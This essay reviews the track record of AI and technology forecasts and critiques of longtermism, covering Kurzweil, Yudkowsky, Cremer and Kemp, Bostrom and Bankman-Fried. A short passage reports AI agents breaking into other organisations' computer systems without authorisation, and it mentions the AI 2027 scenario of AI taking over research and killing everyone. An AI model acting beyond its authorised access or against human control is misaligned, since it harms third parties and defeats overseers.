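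One of taw's readers suggested that anyone who argues that forecasts of this kind nearly always fail should collect old forecasts about science and technology and count how many came true. Several people have since tried to do this.

### Just in time to be saved

If the hope that AI will save them from death distorts people's forecasts, the dates they predict should fall within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for this pattern in the early 1990s. She collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data, but according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, who described her 1993 talk, the years matched for every forecaster.

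In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, combined Pattie Maes's observation with a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau. In his post *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he proposed the "Maes-Garreau law" that favourable predictions about technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime, usually near the end of it. Kelly gathered all the dated predictions of the Singularity he could find. In half of them, it would come before the forecaster died, assuming that everyone lives to 100.

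That is weak support. On Kelly's assumption, a thirty-year-old who expects the Singularity in twenty years would still have fifty years to spare, so the date hardly suggests a fear of missing it. To tell whether hope has distorted the forecasts, we need to know whether the predicted dates cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran this test in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using a database of predictions going back to 1950. Ninety-five predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and for 55 of them Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death in either direction. An earlier version of the analysis, in *AI timeline predictions*, had found 6 out of 37, or 16 per cent. If dates were scattered evenly from thirty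 years before a person's death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would land in that ten-year window by chance.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked the same collection in another way. If people expect AI just before they die, a sixty-year-old should expect it much sooner than a thirty-year-old. But the correlation between age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, close to zero.

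Maes could still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind into a computer would directly save a person from death, while human-level AI by itself would not. The fear of death may therefore distort forecasts of mind copying but not forecasts of human-level AI. Maes's data are lost, so nobody can use them to check this.

### Twenty years away

The database did show a different pattern, with about a third of the predictions putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala mention the usual explanation, that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's career. This would be a bias, but it would come more from convenience than from a wish to live for ever.

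Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions, which suggested that expertise was useless here. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they had apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups because each had given reasons for some predictions and not for others.

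Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 by the forecasters' occupations:

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the difference between them is large, and it fits the accusation better than the Maes-Garreau law does. People who had made AGI their career expected it soonest. Hope could explain this, but so could selection, since young researchers are more likely to go into AGI if they think it is twenty years away than if they think it is two hundred. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* treats this kind of selection as a worse problem than forecasters' supposed preference for dates within their own lifetimes.

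Selection makes the average forecast too early even if every forecaster is honest. AI Impacts suggests a better test of hope, which is to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If hope were the main influence, the optimists should give clearly earlier dates than the pessimists.

### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made an unusually large number of dated predictions, so people argue about his record more than anyone else's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. After 2009 he graded himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent, including a dozen that were off by a year or two.

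Armstrong did not trust this, so he recruited volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine of them rated 172 predictions for 2009 on a scale from true to false, as did a second group from a volunteering website. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 graders and 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the graders rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, with the rest undecided.

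| Year predicted | Graded by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil himself | 86% | 14%, including the partly correct |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | The second group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The gap between the first row and the next two is the best sign of bias in the table, though some of it has other causes. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the book into different predictions. Kurzweil wrote, for instance, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil gets half credit because local roads are still mostly conventional. Words like "typical" and "common" are also hard to grade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also says that his predictions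 are hard to score.

A mark of 42 per cent is not bad in itself, because a person who picked detailed statements about life ten years ahead at random would get nearly all of them wrong. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at judging his own accuracy. Nobody knows how well other people would have done, because hardly anyone else in 1999 wrote down so many predictions with dates.

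Kurzweil's errors for 2019 are better evidence of his hopes than the totals are. The graders agreed completely on only five predictions. They marked all five false, and all five concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and artificial touch so convincing that many people would prefer it to meeting in person. These predictions show enthusiasm for gadgets and have little to do with escaping death. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most business meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but came true the next year because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

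The prediction with the highest score was that a human underclass would still be a problem in 2019. The second-highest was that privacy would remain a major political issue, with nearly everything people do recorded in a database somewhere. Someone who expected technology to end every social evil would not have made either prediction.

Kurzweil's most important forecast is still open. He has said since 1999 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that judges mistake it for a person. Some people already think chatbots have passed easier versions. If he is right about this after being wrong about virtual reality, his average score over hundreds of predictions will have been a poor guide to the most important one.

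### Too early in hope and in fear

Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record in 2022 because many effective altruists relied on Yudkowsky's judgement of the danger. He found two early forecasts with clear dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, to arrive by 2010 at the latest and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he predicted that the AI his small team planned to build would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

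Yudkowsky expected both nanotechnology and AI too soon, but hope can explain only the AI forecast, because he wanted AI and feared nanotechnology. He was also about twenty at the time, and a reviewer who looks for mistakes will find more than a fair sample would contain. His record is a good reason not to take his present estimates on trust, but a weaker reason to think that they are based on what he wants to happen.

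People made the same mistake long before computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling, and turned this into a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Adams, who was famously gloomy, went wrong by treating a trend as a law of nature, and pessimists can do that as easily as optimists.

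Wider reviews of futurists have reached different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked at predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, many for fifty years ahead or more. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) reports that Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious, that Clarke did about as well, and that Heinlein got roughly 35 per cent right. These scores are open to dispute. One reader objected that the graders had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years.

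The programmer Dan Luu instead took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the record he found as "overall quite bad". Luu thought this should make people doubt longtermists' predictions too. The best forecasts he found came from people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the leaders of Microsoft. Their picture of which technologies would matter was remarkably accurate, but they were too vague about dates to be scored. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to his criticism of Karnofsky, says its writer would judge track records quite differently.

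The two men studied different people, so both could be right. *Futurism's Track Record* offers an impression that would fit many of these cases: futurists have been good at seeing what technology could do, often too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting its long-term effects on society. It adds that respectable opinion at the time nearly always underestimated what was possible. If that impression is correct, we should trust these forecasters least when they describe the society that technology will create, which is the part that would make their view utopian.

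The dates may also be wrong because human-level AI is hard to forecast, whatever the forecaster hopes. Experts predict well when they do the same task many times and soon learn whether they were right. A forecaster of human-level AI gets one attempt and may wait decades for the result. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can estimate how long hard work will take, but not how long it will take to have a new idea. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century, although they know exactly what they are looking for. Many early forecasts were only estimates of when computers would be as fast as a brain, made on the assumption that nobody would need new ideas after that.

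### Forecasts since 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might take over AI research. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress, where it could be measured, had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three. The forecasters were again too early, this time about a future they dreaded.

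Some hopeful forecasts have also been too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims, says he was probably wrong, but that the true figure might still be pretty high. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software. This is the company's own count, and the share may be much lower at firms that don't build the tool.

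Cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake, expecting too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records, reported in 2026 that the median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. If hope or fear had distorted forecasts across the whole field, its experts should have overestimated progress.

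Benchmarks are incomplete evidence of ability, since a system can pass an exam in a subject and still be unable to do the job. Even so, this result weakens taw's argument, because the sceptics' rule of expecting less than enthusiasts promise worked well for virtual reality but badly for recent AI tests.

The newest AGI forecasts still differ widely. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters with outstanding records. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute requires AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and quoting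 a date without its definition can make either side look unreasonable.

Risk advocates also predicted how AI would behave, and warned that developers might fail to control capable systems. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company broke into other organisations' real computer systems without their developers' authorisation. This supports the warning, but it does not show that such systems could defeat all human efforts to stop them, which extinction would require.

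### Temperament

According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton thinks techno-utopians and techno-pessimists ultimately differ in disposition and mood, and he attributed his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". That explanation is as much a reason to doubt his worry as it is to doubt Kurzweil's optimism.

Temperament probably explains some of the disagreement. When the evidence allows anything from a 1 per cent to a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a person's estimate has to depend on something else as well, and a cheerful person may well choose a lower number. In the example with Bayes's rule, mood would mainly affect the starting probability, so it would make a large difference to the conclusion even if everybody read the evidence in the same way.

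Mood explains whether people expect AI to be good or bad better than it explains when they expect it. Mark Fisher and John Severini separate these two questions. They think the disagreement about whether AI will transform society at all comes mostly from different views of history, such as whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating. Kurzweil is hopeful about AI and Yudkowsky fears it, but both expect superintelligence within decades. Marc Andreessen is very optimistic and thinks the danger is imaginary.

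Hinton's change of mind is a further reason for doubt. Until shortly before he left Google in 2023, he thought that AI more intelligent than people was thirty to fifty years away, or even further. He said he changed his mind because the new language models worked so well.

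## Does hope for a vast future distort priorities or excuse harm?

Someone could forecast AI perfectly and still be wrong about whom to help and whom it is acceptable to hurt. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field they criticise, give the fullest academic version of the charge that hope for a vast future leads to such mistakes. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

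Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the study of existential risk from the start. This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. On this view, creating a new happy person adds value, just as making an existing person happier does.

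According to transhumanism, enhanced people or digital minds could have very good lives. Under total utilitarianism, the value of a future is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and under strong longtermism, that sum should determine what we do now. Anyone who accepts all three views has a powerful reason to regard the loss of a high-tech future as a catastrophe, and has an overwhelming duty to prevent it.

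Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers match more or less closely. Finding one writer who rejects transhumanism therefore doesn't refute them, but an objection to the whole approach may not apply to a given risk advocate, who might accept only one part of it or none.

### An ideal inside a definition

Bostrom's 2013 classification puts permanent stagnation in the same category as extinction. To see why, suppose that a billion people live on Earth in peace and comfort for the next billion years. If each life lasts a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across our part of the universe could support 10³⁸ simulated lives every century. The peaceful Earth's entire future would contain about 1/10²² as many lives as that civilisation could support in a single century. Compared with that loss, the difference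 between the peaceful Earth and extinction hardly matters.

People can reasonably reject this calculation at several points. They may think that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. They may doubt that simulated minds would feel anything. They may also care more about justice, love and purpose than about the amount of well-being. For them, a billion years of peace would be a triumph. Anyone who calls it an existential catastrophe has taken a side in this disagreement, although the term sounds like a neutral description of a danger.

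Grouping human extinction with other outcomes as "existential catastrophe" can mislead the public. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of human extinction, although Ord's estimate also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

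Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves "potential" open. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know whether we are safe until we know which futures would count as a loss. Ord has a good answer for extinction, which ends every option, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree about that case. His answer works less well for a choice between a free society that stays poor and a rich one that watches everybody. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord saying he does not mean to exclude the environment or other animals. This adds to the list of what matters but doesn't show how to weigh one item against another.

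Talking only about extinction would be the simplest solution, but the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this would leave out other disasters. A worldwide dictatorship might keep most people miserable for as long as humanity lasts, or the survivors of a nuclear war might never again rise above subsistence. Someone who dislikes Bostrom's vision of the future would presumably still want a word for these disasters.

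Greaves suggests defining an existential catastrophe as a large loss of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. She imagines a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so in one sense humanity has kept its full potential, but the expected value of the future is far lower. Her definition does not mention technology and lets people insert their own view of what is valuable. She lists some disagreements about this, including how to weigh suffering against happiness and whether the harm people do to animals might make human extinction a good thing.

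Cremer and Kemp distrust such abstract definitions because a writer can use the word "value" to hide an ideal, though they credit Bostrom with being open about his. They would rather have researchers estimate the risks of extinction and of large catastrophes separately, and leave the ethics of extinction and of different societies to other studies. This seems better for a government, because citizens who see separate estimates for extinction, dictatorship and stagnation can decide for themselves how bad each would be.

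Some later critics have described the ideal less carefully. Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom's 2002 essay defines existential risk as a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth, but the essay's defining sentence includes neither.

### Whose values, which risks and what to stop

Cremer and Kemp think few people share all three parts of the approach. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a small share of consequentialists. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90 per cent were male and the median age was in the early thirties.

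They concede that an unpopular view may be right, but argue that a small group with rich donors and access to governments should not choose risks for everyone. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a later version of the argument, calls the approach undemocratic partly because it suits elites who contribute to the dangers themselves.

Defenders can answer that every field attracts people who care unusually strongly about its subject, and nobody expects vets to feel about animals as the average person does. This is a good answer while the specialists are only doing research, but a weak one once they recommend policies that everyone else must live under. A better reply is that people not yet born have no vote, so even a perfectly democratic decision may neglect them.

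In the objection about categories, Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands history well enough to separate existential risks from "merely" global catastrophes, such as a plague that kills a tenth of humanity. One disaster can make the next one worse. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which seems unlikely to kill everyone. But if a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for years, temperatures would rise quickly while the survivors were least able to cope. A researcher who asks only whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself will miss such combinations.

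They also complain that AI gets priority over climate change because people can tell a more complete story about how AI would kill everyone, while data limit what anyone can claim about the climate. But having more data about a hazard does not make it more dangerous, and a hazard may need more research because it is poorly understood.

Cremer and Kemp's most practical objection is that the field dismissed the idea of stopping a dangerous technology. Its leading writers preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone can tell years in advance which inventions will be dangerous, and why finely adjusting the pace of technologies worldwide should be easier than a ban. One answer is that a laboratory can start work on a vaccine without anyone else's agreement, whereas a ban fails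 if one powerful country ignores it. This answer is less convincing for AI, because research meant to make a system safer can also make it more useful and speed up its development.

Ord claims that giving up all further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05 per cent per century for the natural risk of extinction. At that rate humanity would last for 200,000 years on average. Ord is right in the very long run, but only someone who gives great weight to what happens after the next 200,000 years would treat his claim as a reason to reject a halt to technology today.

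Their own example of a successful ban is a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon. The example is fairly weak because changing the weather was difficult anyway and there was little money in it, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits.

Much of this objection is out of date. Many risk advocates have called for a halt since 2023, and some want a treaty to enforce it. Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* divides the field's history into three waves, the first of which was explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Cremer and Kemp's description fits that wave best, though they think its definitions still dominate.

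In a post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared offending donors. Several people who make funding decisions replied that they would not hold the paper against its writers, and some offered to fund more criticism. One commenter thought the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. That complaint is partly fair where the paper discusses differential development, because it hardly considers what a supporter would say. Cremer also wrote that she and Kemp agree with some aspects of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism.

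### The arithmetic of delay

Cremer and Kemp name three papers by Bostrom as the clearest statements of the approach. The most striking, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Bostrom makes one estimate for simulated people and another for people with ordinary bodies, both for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours.

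| Step | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ (10⁴² computer operations a second, divided by 10¹⁷ for each brain) | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | More than 10¹³ |

The last row assumes a life lasts a century, or about 3 billion seconds. Even the lower estimate gives more than ten trillion lives lost for every second of delay. Bostrom thinks it matters only that the numbers are huge, not exactly how large they are.

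Bostrom tells utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" rather than develop technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point would gain at least as much. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion.

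Some technology leaders use only the first half of this reasoning, claiming that humanity loses a galaxy for each year AI is delayed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that humanity could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct. The forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from never settling space rather than the loss from settling it late. On Bostrom's figures, then, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should oppose the accelerationists.

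But the same figures can make present people almost irrelevant. If cutting the risk by one in a million justifies a delay of 1,000 years, it also justifies asking some forty generations to do without any medicine that the delay holds back. Most people would refuse, and they could do so while still believing that future lives matter, though not so much that nothing else counts.

Similar reasoning has led to at least one conclusion that many people find offensive. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He thought that rich countries produce more innovation, so saving a life there does more for the distant future. Torres has often quoted this passage, which shows that longtermist reasoning can distort someone's priorities.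 But other things are not equal, because saving a life costs far less in a poor country.

Spending is a better test of actual priorities. Cremer and Kemp calculated in December 2021 that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, had given a total of $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. That same year, it planned to give $300 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly fight malaria and other causes of early death in poor countries. A donor who thought only the far future mattered would not have divided the money this way.

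### The case from people alive now

Bostrom also considered readers who care about existing people but don't wish to create more. For them, extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a total of 240 billion years. He called this a large disaster, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. He added that people who might live long enough to gain a vastly longer life also have a reason to want technology to advance quickly. That idea underlies his 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence.

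In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman based the case for preventing catastrophes on the interests of the present generation, without assuming that anyone would live forever. They used the standard method American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure American agencies use.

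Thornley and Shulman thought that a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With round figures, the calculation goes like this:

1. The United States has about 330 million people, so 0.1 per cent of them is 330,000 expected deaths prevented.
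2. At 10 million dollars each, preventing these deaths is worth 3,300 billion dollars.
3. The benefit is about eight times the cost, without counting a single foreigner or anyone not yet born.

The weak point in Thornley and Shulman's argument is their estimate of what the money would achieve, which nobody can check. But the measures would still pay for themselves if they were only an eighth as effective as estimated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of economic growth, in which a benevolent planner would spend a remarkable amount to reduce AI risk even if the risk were low.

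Thornley and Shulman had another reason for wanting governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that the longtermist case would require a government to impose extreme costs on its own citizens for a tiny reduction in risk, which voters would never accept. Cost-benefit analysis supports a lot of spending but also limits it. A risk advocate who relies on it needs none of the three parts of the techno-utopian approach.

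### How continuing risk shrinks the future

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the huge expected values on different grounds. He mainly targets a calculation like one that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom multiplied the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth alone could support by a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The result is 100 million (10⁸) lives, for a change in risk far too small for anyone to notice.

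Thorstad objects that this calculation assumes humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger. If every later century is also dangerous, humanity probably won't last that long. With a constant risk *r* in each century, a humanity that survives this century can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. At Ord's figure of one in six, that is six centuries instead of ten million.

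The table applies this to Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk, with a billion people living in each century:

| Risk in every later century | Centuries expected | Lives expected | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 6 billion | 60 lives |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 1 million lives |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

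Saving 60 lives is well worth doing, but it doesn't outweigh every other good cause. So people who think humanity faces great danger in every century should expect less benefit from reducing the danger in this one, because something else will probably destroy the future they saved.

Supporters of the huge values usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", when the danger is high but will later fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people will live on many planets or a friendly superintelligence will protect them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes bringing existential risk below 0.001 per cent per century, which is the third row of the table. Thorstad thinks the time-of-perils reply works only if the perils end soon and the risk becomes extremely low, and that nobody has given good reasons to expect both. He adds that populations may shrink, as they are already starting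 to do in many rich countries, rather than grow to fill the available space.

The charge of utopianism has a real basis here. Anyone who thinks that tiny reductions in risk are worth millions of lives has to believe that humanity will become almost perfectly safe and stay that way. The record of such hopeful forecasts about the far future gives little reason for confidence. Thorstad's objection does not apply to Thornley and Shulman's case, because they count only people who are already alive.

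### When the end is paradise

Bad priorities can lead a person to neglect others. Critics also worry that a promised paradise could justify actively harming them.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic version in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian engineering", which starts from a plan for the ideal society, with "piecemeal engineering", which tries to remove the worst present evils one at a time. He thought the utopian method leads to violence because people cannot settle by argument which society is ideal. Those in charge have to suppress anyone who disagrees and, since the work takes generations, stop people from changing their minds. A piecemeal reformer makes smaller mistakes and can correct them.

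By this standard, trying to prevent extinction is closer to piecemeal work, because it fights a particular evil and people with very different ideals can agree on it. Popper also gives a reason to be cautious about superintelligence, since nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. His criticism applies much better to the pursuit of technological maturity, which is a final goal that people disagree about deeply.

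The psychologist Steven Pinker put the argument in numerical terms in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). If everyone in utopia is happy forever, its value is infinite, and any finite number of deaths seems justified to achieve it. The planners come to see people who hear about the plan and oppose it as evil, because only those opponents are preventing infinite happiness. Bostrom's figures are finite, but 10³⁸ lives a century is large enough to support the same reasoning.

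In October 2021 Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, similarly warned that focusing on existential risk can make every problem except extinction seem almost insignificant, and can be used to justify almost anything that helps humanity spread beyond Earth. He pointed out that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He did not accuse current writers on existential risk of wanting atrocities, but noted that Marx had not foreseen those crimes either. Singer still wanted to reduce the risk of extinction, preferably in ways that also help people now and in the near future. Torres made the argument more fiercely the same year, asking what could be ruled out if the end is paradise.

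These writers describe a danger that has been real in other movements. To apply it to longtermists, a critic must also assume that whatever produces the most value is permitted. Bostrom calculates that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than *saving* a billion lives. It doesn't follow that anyone may *kill* a billion people to achieve it, any more than a surgeon may kill one patient to give his organs to five others. Some utilitarians reject in principle the distinction between killing people and failing to save them, so the warning applies mainly to them.

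Fear can also excuse harm without any hope for utopia. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments answer a threat with emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the danger of nuclear war led it to give one person the authority to order a nuclear launch. None of this depended on longtermism. A government that believed AI might kill its citizens could abuse its powers in the same way, even if it gave no thought to a vast future.

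### A world that needs watching

Critics who argue that longtermists might excuse harm often cite Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every million would want to use it, and ordinary police would arrive too late.

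The hypothesis is that such a technology will eventually appear if development continues, and that it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people find much better ways to police individuals and control states. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials watch with the help of AI. Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". Whether he recommends it depends on which passage one reads:

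| What Bostrom says | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| There may be a black ball in the urn. | A hypothesis, which he does not claim to have proved |
| If there is, stabilising the world would take real-time surveillance everywhere. | A consequence, if the hypothesis is true |
| In some scenarios the system must exist before the invention does. | A consequence, but one that may require action now |
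| People with influence over policing or global governance should consider that fundamental changes might be the only solution. | Advice to people today, though only to consider something |

The first two statements don't commit anyone to building anything, and Bostrom writes that such a system could also have very bad consequences, including a lasting tyranny. The third is more troubling because, if surveillance has to come first, governments would need to build it before they know whether it is necessary. Nordmann criticised this habit of beginning with an "if" and ending with a demand on the present. The fourth statement, from a popular article of 2021, comes closest to a recommendation. Cremer and Kemp are right that a would-be autocrat could quote it, and they point out that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

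Hope for a vast future plays little part in this argument. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so a person who cares only about people alive today could reach the same conclusion about home-made nuclear bombs. The utopian ideal matters when he considers the alternative, which is to stop technological development. In the popular article he calls this "hardly realistic" and says it would sacrifice so much that it would be a catastrophe "in its own right". Someone who does not regard stagnation as a catastrophe might well prefer giving up some inventions to wearing the tag.

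### Bankman-Fried's fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried is the most damaging real case. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of the best-known donors to effective altruism, and set up a fund for longtermist projects, which Beckstead ran. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers discovered that billions of dollars of their money had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

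There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried had an extreme attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. He was willing to play it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent. But the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840.

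Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" could be justified within utilitarianism. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help the prosecution, but her account fits what he told Cowen.

Other evidence suggests his morality was partly for show. Shortly after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He answered that a lot of it was, though not all.

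To link Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud to longtermism in particular, one would want evidence that he took the money because he thought future people mattered more than his customers. The best-known testimony doesn't go that far. His main concern was animal suffering when he decided to earn money to give away, years before he set up the longtermist fund. Prosecutors said he used customers' money to repay Alameda's lenders and to buy property, investments and political influence. A man who ignores rules and loves enormous bets could commit the same fraud to help animals or to benefit himself.

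The evidence therefore points to his contempt for rules and appetite for risk more than any hope for the far future. Critics can still fairly say that a movement that encouraged people to maximise expected value should have worried more about someone who took that advice so literally.

### Limits on the arithmetic

Longtermists have offered several ways to limit such reasoning. One appeals to moral uncertainty. Since nobody knows which moral theory is true, we should give some weight to theories that forbid fraud and killing no matter the benefits.

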